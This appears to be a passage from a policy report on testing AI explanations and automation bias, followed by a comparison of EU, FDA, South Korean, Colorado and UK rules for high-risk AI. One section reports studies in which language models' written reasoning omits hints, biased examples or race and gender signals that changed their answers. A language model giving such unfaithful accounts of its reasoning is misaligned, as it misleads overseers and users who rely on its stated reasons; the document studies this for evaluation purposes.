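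| | Recommendation only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Officers right when the model was right | 136 of 160 (85%) | 152 of 160 (95%) |
| Officers right when the model was wrong | 20 of 40 (50%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| All decisions | 156 of 200 (78%) | 164 of 200 (82%) |

The explanation improved the overall result by four percentage points, but the officers caught fewer of the model's mistakes. It made them more willing to agree with the model, which helps only when the model is right. Human oversight exists mainly to catch the model's mistakes, so on that measure the explanation failed. But the sample is too small for a firm conclusion, since the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point drop in the share of mistakes caught runs from a fall of about 41 points to a rise of one. A better test would include more cases in which the model was wrong, even if they had to be added deliberately.

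In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Participants who saw explanations did no better than those who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

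*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Supporting explanations similarly increased their reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Developers have little reason to design in contradictions, but they could add sources, for example by having recruitment software link each claim about a candidate to the relevant line of the CV.

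The most relevant study for the tumour-detection device is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), in which Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing problems from case notes and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone over eighty. Heat maps served as the explanations.

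| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps sometimes highlighted parts of the X-ray with no bearing on the diagnosis, which could have warned the clinicians. But the heat maps' 2.3-point benefit with the biased AI was small enough to be due to chance. The clinicians took part through an online survey and couldn't consult colleagues or order another test, so the losses might be smaller on a ward. Still, a manufacturer that cites heat maps as a safeguard against errors should have to show that radiologists using them notice errors.

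Readable models have this problem too. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants predicted New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some could see the model's formula. Those who saw a formula with only two inputs were better at predicting what the model would do, a property ISO/IEC call simulatability. But they did not follow its advice more sensibly, and people who could see the model's formula were worse at noticing its large mistakes about unusual apartments. The researchers suggested that the extra detail had overloaded participants. When the researchers drew attention to the unusual features, the difference disappeared.

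The effect of explanations on over-reliance depends on the task, the display and the users' expertise, so a provider can't show how its own system's explanations affect users by citing a study of someone else's system.

### A language model's stated reasoning

A language model's written reasons need a separate test because they can be fluent and plausible but still omit what changed the answer. Researchers add something to the prompt that influences the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it.

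Early results were poor. Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested models from 2023 by giving them examples in which the correct answer was always option (A). This led the models to choose (A) more often, but only one of 426 explanations supporting these biased answers mentioned the pattern.

Later models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, were better but still unreliable. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

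Another test from the same year gave much more favourable results. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. A model that answers "yes" to both, with plausible reasons each time, must have given at least one faulty explanation. They found systematic contradictions in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model did badly on the other test, so a provider that reports a single "faithfulness score" should have to specify what it tested.

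The most troubling result for high-risk uses comes from a 2025 study of hiring, in which Karvonen and Marks tested several commercial and open models on realistic job applications, changing only details that signalled the candidate's race or gender. When the prompt included context such as a company's culture and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias, so a recruiter who read the reasons for each rejection would have missed it. Rerunning the applications with the names swapped revealed it.

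Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the percentages are a poor guide to a system on sale at the end of 2026. But the tests are easy to repeat, and a provider should repeat them whenever its supplier changes the model. Stated reasoning that mentions a candidate's age is still a strong warning, although age may have mattered even when the reasoning leaves it out.

### What the standards require

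None of the most relevant standards appears to set a pass mark for explanations. TS 6254, the most detailed, is meant to describe methods, from heat maps to rationales generated by the system itself, and give guidance on when they apply. It has a clause of about two pages on evaluating the "explainability component", and it defines behavioural accuracy and simulatability, but it does not specify how much of either is enough. The March 2025 draft, published by ISO/IEC, also had an annex on the limits of explanations, with headings such as "Confirmation bias", "Over-interpretation", "Excessive persuasion" and "Information overload". These match the experimental findings well, but the annex is only informative.

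CEN/CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), an international standard that the European bodies adopted unchanged, catalogues information that an organisation might disclose about a system, its models and its data. Some elements may not apply to a given system, and an organisation may weigh the benefits of each disclosure against its drawbacks. The standard can help a provider organise its instructions for use, but a provider could fill in much of the catalogue without explaining any of the system's decisions.

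The European drafts matter more because they could give a presumption of conformity once the Commission cites them. JTC 21 has split its trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229, into parts. Part 2, prEN 18229-2, is now the transparency standard, although BSI's slides had used that number for accuracy and robustness. According to its abstract, CEN-CENELEC intend it to contain requirements and guidance for transparency in any sector, but the abstract mentions no measure of explanation quality.

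Part 3, on human oversight, went out for comment in August 2026 and comes closer to the experiments described above. CEN-CENELEC's draft has one clause on testing for automation bias and another on helping overseers interpret outputs. The testing clause is less than a page long, so it has little room for a detailed protocol or for limits that differ by use. The provider will probably have to design the test and decide what result is acceptable.

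In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) propose that harmonised standards refer to the state of research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. Such a reference would at least stop a provider from treating a warning in the manual as sufficient when the research suggests it isn't.

The mapping by Buscemi and colleagues sets no threshold for how good an explanation must be. The first of its two explainability tests checks that the system provides explanations through a recognised technique, such as feature attribution, and the second checks that visual tools highlight relevant parts of the input. The model in the Florida experiment could have passed the first test, since LIME is a recognised technique and its output was easy to understand.

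CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025) identifies the Act's coverage of many different techniques and uses as a central challenge in applying it. This variety explains why there is no single pass mark, but a standard could still set minimum requirements for the evidence. It could require providers to report fidelity separately for unfavourable decisions, to repeat each explanation a set number of times, and to include enough wrong outputs in any test with users. Providers would still choose their own limits, but an authority could compare the results.

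### Readable models, tested explanations or performance tests

Some researchers would avoid most of these tests by requiring readable models wherever the stakes are high. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in 2019. Rudin argued that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. A readable model doesn't need a separate explanation that could misrepresent it. Rudin also disputes that opaque models are generally more accurate on data with meaningful columns, such as income and debt. In a 2018 competition to explain loan decisions, organised by the credit-scoring company FICO, Rudin's team built a readable model about as accurate as the opaque ones the team tried.

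Readable models also make it easier to find faults that accuracy figures do not show. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues described a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death. It had learned that asthma lowered the risk, because patients with asthma in the hospital records had been sent straight to intensive care and died less often. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. The researchers could see the rule and remove it. They suspected that a neural network trained on the same data had learned the same rule, but it would have been harder to find there.

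This position has two serious weaknesses. First, nobody has a readable model that detects tumours on CT scans or recognises faces as well as a neural network does, so a strict rule would lead to deaths in some uses and amount to a ban in others. Second, the apartment experiments suggest that being able to read a model doesn't make people better at catching its mistakes. Experts who examine a model before release may benefit more from a readable model than staff who use it in a hurry.

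Accepting any explanation that passes tests would keep the more accurate models available. It also suits the product-safety approach, in which the law sets the result and the provider chooses the method. But there is no agreed correct explanation to compare with, so each test checks only one aspect of an explanation. A provider that knows the test can build an explanation to pass it, and under internal control the provider also chooses the test and the pass mark. This option is credible only if the assessor picks the cases, uses real records and can rerun the model.

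The remaining option is to rely on performance testing without requiring explanations. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current methods can't reliably explain individual medical decisions, and that thorough validation is a better safeguard. Doctors prescribe some medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. Bisconti and Galisai take a similar view of proof of safety in general, though they still want interfaces that let operators inspect the key variables behind an output.

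Performance tests can miss a model that is right for the wrong reasons. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues found in 2018 that networks trained to detect pneumonia could identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, and some did worse at hospitals that had supplied no training data. Testing at new hospitals exposed the problem without any explanation of the networks' outputs, which supports performance testing, but only if somebody thinks to run the right test. A refused borrower also can't learn from a test result whether the bank used a wrong debt record. EU law gives many loan applicants a right to that kind of information, so performance testing alone isn't enough in lending.

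The best choice therefore depends on the use. For credit scoring, a readable model should be the default because it suits the data, the loss of accuracy is often small, and the bank needs reasons it can defend. A provider that prefers an opaque model should have to show how many additional reliable borrowers the model would approve, and that its explanations of refusals pass fidelity tests. If the gain is substantial, rejecting the opaque model would also harm people.

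For the tumour-detection device, evidence from several hospitals matters more than any heat map, and the manufacturer should test the maps with radiologists before presenting them as a safeguard. For police face recognition, error rates should be measured under realistic conditions, and officers should compare the photographs themselves, because attributing a match to particular pixels would add little to what they can see. Providers of recruitment software built on a language model should swap the names on a few thousand applications and report how many decisions change, rather than offer the model's stated reasons as evidence that the software is fair.

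## High-risk AI rules outside the European Union

A company that has prepared one of the three example systems for the European market can't assume that regulators elsewhere will accept the work. In the United States, a federal agency reviews the tumour-detection device itself. Colorado regulates lending decisions made with a scoring model but does not require anyone to assess the model first. South Korea's general AI law has a list much like Annex III but requires almost no outside assessment. The United Kingdom leaves AI to the regulators that already supervise banks, hospitals and police forces.

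### The FDA's review of AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no separate statute for AI. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, whether or not it uses AI. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. A product that explains its advice well can therefore fall outside the FDA's remit. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so the FDA still regulates the tumour-detection device.

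Most AI medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. New types of device with low or moderate risk go through the De Novo procedure, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

Equivalence can be a weak test, because each device in a long chain may resemble the one before it while the newest differs greatly from the first. For some types of device, however, FDA regulations add requirements more specific than any in the AI Act. The rule for software that marks suspicious areas on scans (21 CFR 892.2070) requires evidence that readers perform better with the device than without it. The test data must also include enough cases from important subgroups to calculate a confidence interval for each.

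FDA staff normally do the review. The manufacturer pays a fee to the agency and can't take its application to a more lenient competitor, as it could if notified bodies did the review. Private reviewers may examine some lower-risk devices, but the FDA makes the final decision. The manufacturer must also run a quality management system under FDA rules, which since February 2026 have incorporated ISO 13485, a standard that European device makers also use. The FDA publishes a short summary of each clearance. Device law gives patients no right to an explanation of a result.

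### Approving changes in advance

Congress added section 515C to the device statute in December 2022. It lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, after which the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
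- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks set in advance; and
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

The manufacturer of the tumour-detection device might plan to retrain it on scans from two new makes of scanner. The protocol could allow a release under the plan only if sensitivity stays above 93% on scans the developers have never used, and specificity does not fall. Adding a new use, such as detecting fractures, would need a fresh application.

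Small approved changes could still add up to a very different device. Section 515C limits this by requiring later applicants to compare their products with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one the maker has since changed under a plan.

The main difference from the EU's exemption for planned changes is who approves the plan. A credit-scoring company under internal control approves its own plan, while a device maker in the United States needs the FDA's approval. But the FDA does not examine each update before release, so it still depends on the manufacturer to run the tests honestly.

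### South Korea's AI Basic Act

On 22 January 2026, South Korea began to apply its general AI law, together with the decree that implements it, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. The Act also applies to foreign companies, as the law firm Cooley notes in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

Apart from the rules for the most powerful models, the strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas, including medical devices, employment and loan assessments, and biometric analysis for criminal investigations. All three example systems therefore fall within these areas. The government can add others by decree.

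In South Korea, operators decide whether their system is high-impact and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm it. A system on the list qualifies only if it can also have a significant impact. Korean newspapers reported in January 2026 that the ministry thought almost nothing on the market qualified except highly automated vehicles, because people still made the final decisions elsewhere. If the ministry keeps that view, a credit model whose scores an officer reviews would not be subject to the duties for high-impact systems. The European Commission, by contrast, does not treat such review as grounds for exemption.

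Under Article 34, operators of high-impact AI must manage its risks, protect users, provide for human supervision and keep documents that show what they did. The decree requires them to keep these documents for five years. Operators must also have a plan for explaining results, the main criteria behind them and the training data, but only as far as is technically feasible. A lender with an opaque neural network could argue that detailed reasons are not feasible, which would reward it for choosing a model that is hard to explain. People subject to fully automated decisions have a stronger right to an explanation under Korea's data-protection law.

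Korea's AI Basic Act does not require an outside body to approve a system before sale. It encourages voluntary certification and assessments of the effect on fundamental rights, and directs public bodies to favour products that have been certified or assessed. This preference could matter to a company selling face recognition to the police, but much less to one selling credit models to private banks. Medical devices still need approval under Korea's device law.

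Fines under South Korea's AI law can reach 30 million won, or about $20,000. When the Ministry of Science and ICT announced the draft decree, it promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. It also rejected calls to suspend the law's duties, as Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*.

### Colorado's law and its revisions

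Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), the original law, covered decisions about education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, and health, legal and essential government services. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care and mandated annual impact assessments, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

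Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They couldn't agree in 2025 and instead postponed the start date to June 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026). In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. The US Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that a duty to prevent unintentional disparities between groups violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

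A federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement of Colorado's AI bias law on 27 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). On 14 May, Governor Polis signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

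The details were still unsettled in the autumn. Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules before the law takes effect, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The office proposed a first draft on 11 August and an interim draft on 6 October, and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. The litigation may also resume, since the April order anticipated a new filing by xAI within 28 days of new legislation or new rules (HR Dive, 2026). On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

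The new law covers computerised tools that "materially influence" decisions in seven areas, including lending, employment and health care. The tool does not have to use AI, so a simple points scorecard may be covered. FDA-regulated devices are exempt, and police investigations are not among the seven areas.

Developers must give deployers a description of the intended uses, the categories of training data, known limitations and instructions for human review. They must also supply the information a deployer reasonably needs to explain a decision, whereas the AI Act gives a bank no clear right to such help from its software supplier. Developers and deployers must both keep records for three years. The law does not require anyone to measure a model's accuracy or test it for bias, and no assessor asks for test results before the model is used. Lenders still have a reason to test, because they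 are liable for discrimination under other laws.

If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must describe the decision and the tool's role in it within thirty days, without waiting for a request. The person can then have incorrect data corrected and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The statute does not explicitly require deployers to give reasons, but the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) did. Citing the company's internal standards would be insufficient, while "credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough. If a risk score was a principal reason, the deployer would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. Lenders are used to this because federal credit law already requires specific reasons for a refusal, but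 employers and landlords often are not.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected to parts of the October draft, including its presumption that a tool influenced a decision if a reviewer saw the tool's output and the decision agreed with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues for the Chamber that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer may reach the same result independently. That is true of any single decision, but the deployer can rebut the presumption with records of an independent review. A rejected applicant would never see those records, so it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the deployer.

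Enforcement may be the law's weakest part. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 most companies first get sixty days to correct a violation. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, but the legislature provided only $46,190 to implement the law in its first budget year. It assumed the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post, which is very little for a state with many lenders, employers and landlords.

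### The United Kingdom's regulators and assurance market

The British government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields: safety and robustness, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest decisions. The principles have no statutory force, and there is no list of high-risk systems.

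The rules therefore depend on who uses the system. The MHRA, which regulates medicines and devices, oversees the tumour-detection device, and an "approved body", the British counterpart of a notified body, assesses all but the lowest-risk devices. No outside body has to assess a credit model before a bank uses it, but the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, expects larger banks to keep an inventory of their models and to have people independent of the developers validate them. This is stricter on independence than internal control under the AI Act.

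In the UK, data-protection law provides the right to an explanation. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company that makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement must give that person information about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. As in the EU, a bank whose officers exercise real judgement may fall outside this rule, but the UK has no equivalent of Article 86 of the EU AI Act to cover the bank's customers.

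No assessment was compulsory for the face recognition software used by South Wales Police. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in *Bridges* that the force had breached its duty to consider equality, because it had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential. The ruling required police forces to investigate bias, but did not specify a test for it or a limit on how much is acceptable.

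In December 2025 the Home Office published tests by the National Physical Laboratory of software that police already used to search for suspects' faces. At one setting, the software returned false matches in 5.5% of searches for Black people and 4.0% for Asian people, compared with 0.04% for white people. The independent tests revealed this fault, but an assessment before purchase could have done so before the police relied on the software.

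The government also wants companies to buy assurance voluntarily. It estimated in 2024 that 524 firms in the UK supplied AI assurance, such as audits, tests and certification. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025 acknowledged that buyers can't easily judge the quality of these services and that assurance firms struggle to get the information they need from developers. New York's bias auditors had the same trouble. The roadmap proposes a code of ethics, a skills framework and eventually professional certification for people who provide assurance. These measures could improve audits, but they won't affect companies that choose not to be audited.

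### How voluntary NIST documents acquire legal weight

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company mapping the risks of a credit model, for example, identifies who could be harmed and how, then chooses measurements and acts on the results. NIST does not regulate AI companies, set thresholds their systems must meet, or certify anyone.

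Colorado's 2024 law offered a defence to a company that found and corrected its own violation and otherwise complied with the latest NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, as the insurance publisher IRMI explains. The NIST framework would have worked a little like a harmonised standard, since following it would have improved a company's legal position. The resemblance is limited because a European authority can test a provider's compliance with a clause that requires a particular procedure, whereas the NIST framework leaves the choice of measures to the company.

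Colorado's 2026 law dropped this defence and names no technical standard. A Colorado lender that adopted the framework for legal protection has lost that protection, though its records may still help in a discrimination case. By contrast, Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers a violation through internal review if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or a comparable framework.

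NIST also tests face-recognition algorithms that developers submit, running them all on the same large sets of photographs and publishing the error rates. In 2019 it reported on 189 algorithms and found that many produced false matches ten to a hundred times more often for some demographic groups than for others. Article 15 of the AI Act asks the Commission to encourage shared benchmarks of this kind. A police force can use the results to choose a supplier, but the tests do not cover the force's own cameras, match threshold or officers.

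### Whether an assessment counts abroad

Governments sometimes sign mutual recognition agreements, under which each accepts the other's assessors without treating the other's rules as equivalent to its own. Under the EU's agreement with Japan, for example, a Japanese body can certify radio equipment against EU requirements, but a certificate that the equipment meets Japanese requirements has no effect in the EU.

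Article 39 of the AI Act lets assessors from outside the EU act as notified bodies if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet equivalent requirements. No agreement appears to cover the Act yet. British bodies lost their status as EU notified bodies with Brexit, and the trade agreement that followed did not restore it, which is presumably why BSI sought accreditation in the Netherlands.

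The history of medical devices suggests that mutual recognition will come slowly. The EU and the United States included devices in a 1998 mutual recognition agreement, but never made that part fully operational. The EU's arrangement with Switzerland worked until May 2021, when new EU device rules began to apply before the two sides had updated it. Swiss manufacturers then had to appoint a representative in the EU and relabel products that had not changed.

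Governments can also accept foreign assessments without an agreement. Great Britain accepts the CE mark on many medical devices, although the EU does not accept the British mark. The United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and Brazil share a programme in which one audit of a device maker's quality management system serves all five. The audit does not replace the FDA's review of the device, and the EU takes part in the programme only as an observer.

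International standards help companies more with the work of compliance than with getting approval. A device maker, for example, can use the same ISO 13485 system in Europe and the United States. World Trade Organization rules require members to base technical regulations on international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. The EU can argue that ISO/IEC 42001 was inappropriate for Article 17 because it does not adequately protect the people a system affects. But a Korean company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 must still do additional work to follow EN 18286.

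### Differences of substance and of form

| | Systems covered | Who checks | Against what | Records | Explanation owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Regulated products and listed uses | Provider, notified body or authority | Essential requirements, supported by standards | Annex IV file for ten years, logs for six months | Role of the system and main elements of the decision, on request |
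| US FDA | Medical devices, with or without AI | FDA before sale, for most AI devices | Equivalence to an existing device, or safety and effectiveness | Application and quality-system records | None to patients |
| South Korea | High-impact AI in ten areas, plus any added by decree | Operator, with optional certification | Duties in the Act and decree | Evidence of measures taken, for five years | Results and main criteria, where feasible |
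| Colorado | Tools that materially influence decisions in seven areas | Nobody beforehand; the attorney general afterwards | Disclosure duties | Compliance records for three years | Decision and role of the tool within thirty days; reasons under the draft rules |
| United Kingdom | Depends on the sector | Sector regulators; approved bodies for most devices | Existing law and five non-binding principles | Depends on the sector | Information about significant automated decisions |

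The regimes use different labels for largely the same uses of AI. A loan assessment, for example, is "high-risk" in the EU, "high-impact" in Korea and a "consequential decision" in Colorado. Much of the paperwork also overlaps. A dated test report with the model version, the data and the error rates for each group would be useful under all five regimes, even if each requires it in a different file.

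Who assesses the system is an important difference between these regimes for medical devices and biometrics, but less so for lending, because none of them requires an outside body to approve a credit model before a bank uses it. The EU still requires much more of the model's provider than Colorado does. Under the EU rules, the provider must test the model, justify the results and accept liability for a false declaration. Colorado relies on rejected applicants to notice mistakes and on a small public office to act.

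Regulators also differ in the evidence they accept. The FDA's rule for tumour-marking software requires a test of the radiologist and the device together, so a European certificate based mainly on the device's own accuracy would lack the main evidence the FDA needs. The duty to explain differs too. A borrower refused a loan in Colorado should be told about the model without asking, one in the EU usually has to ask, and one in Korea may be told that an explanation was not technically feasible.
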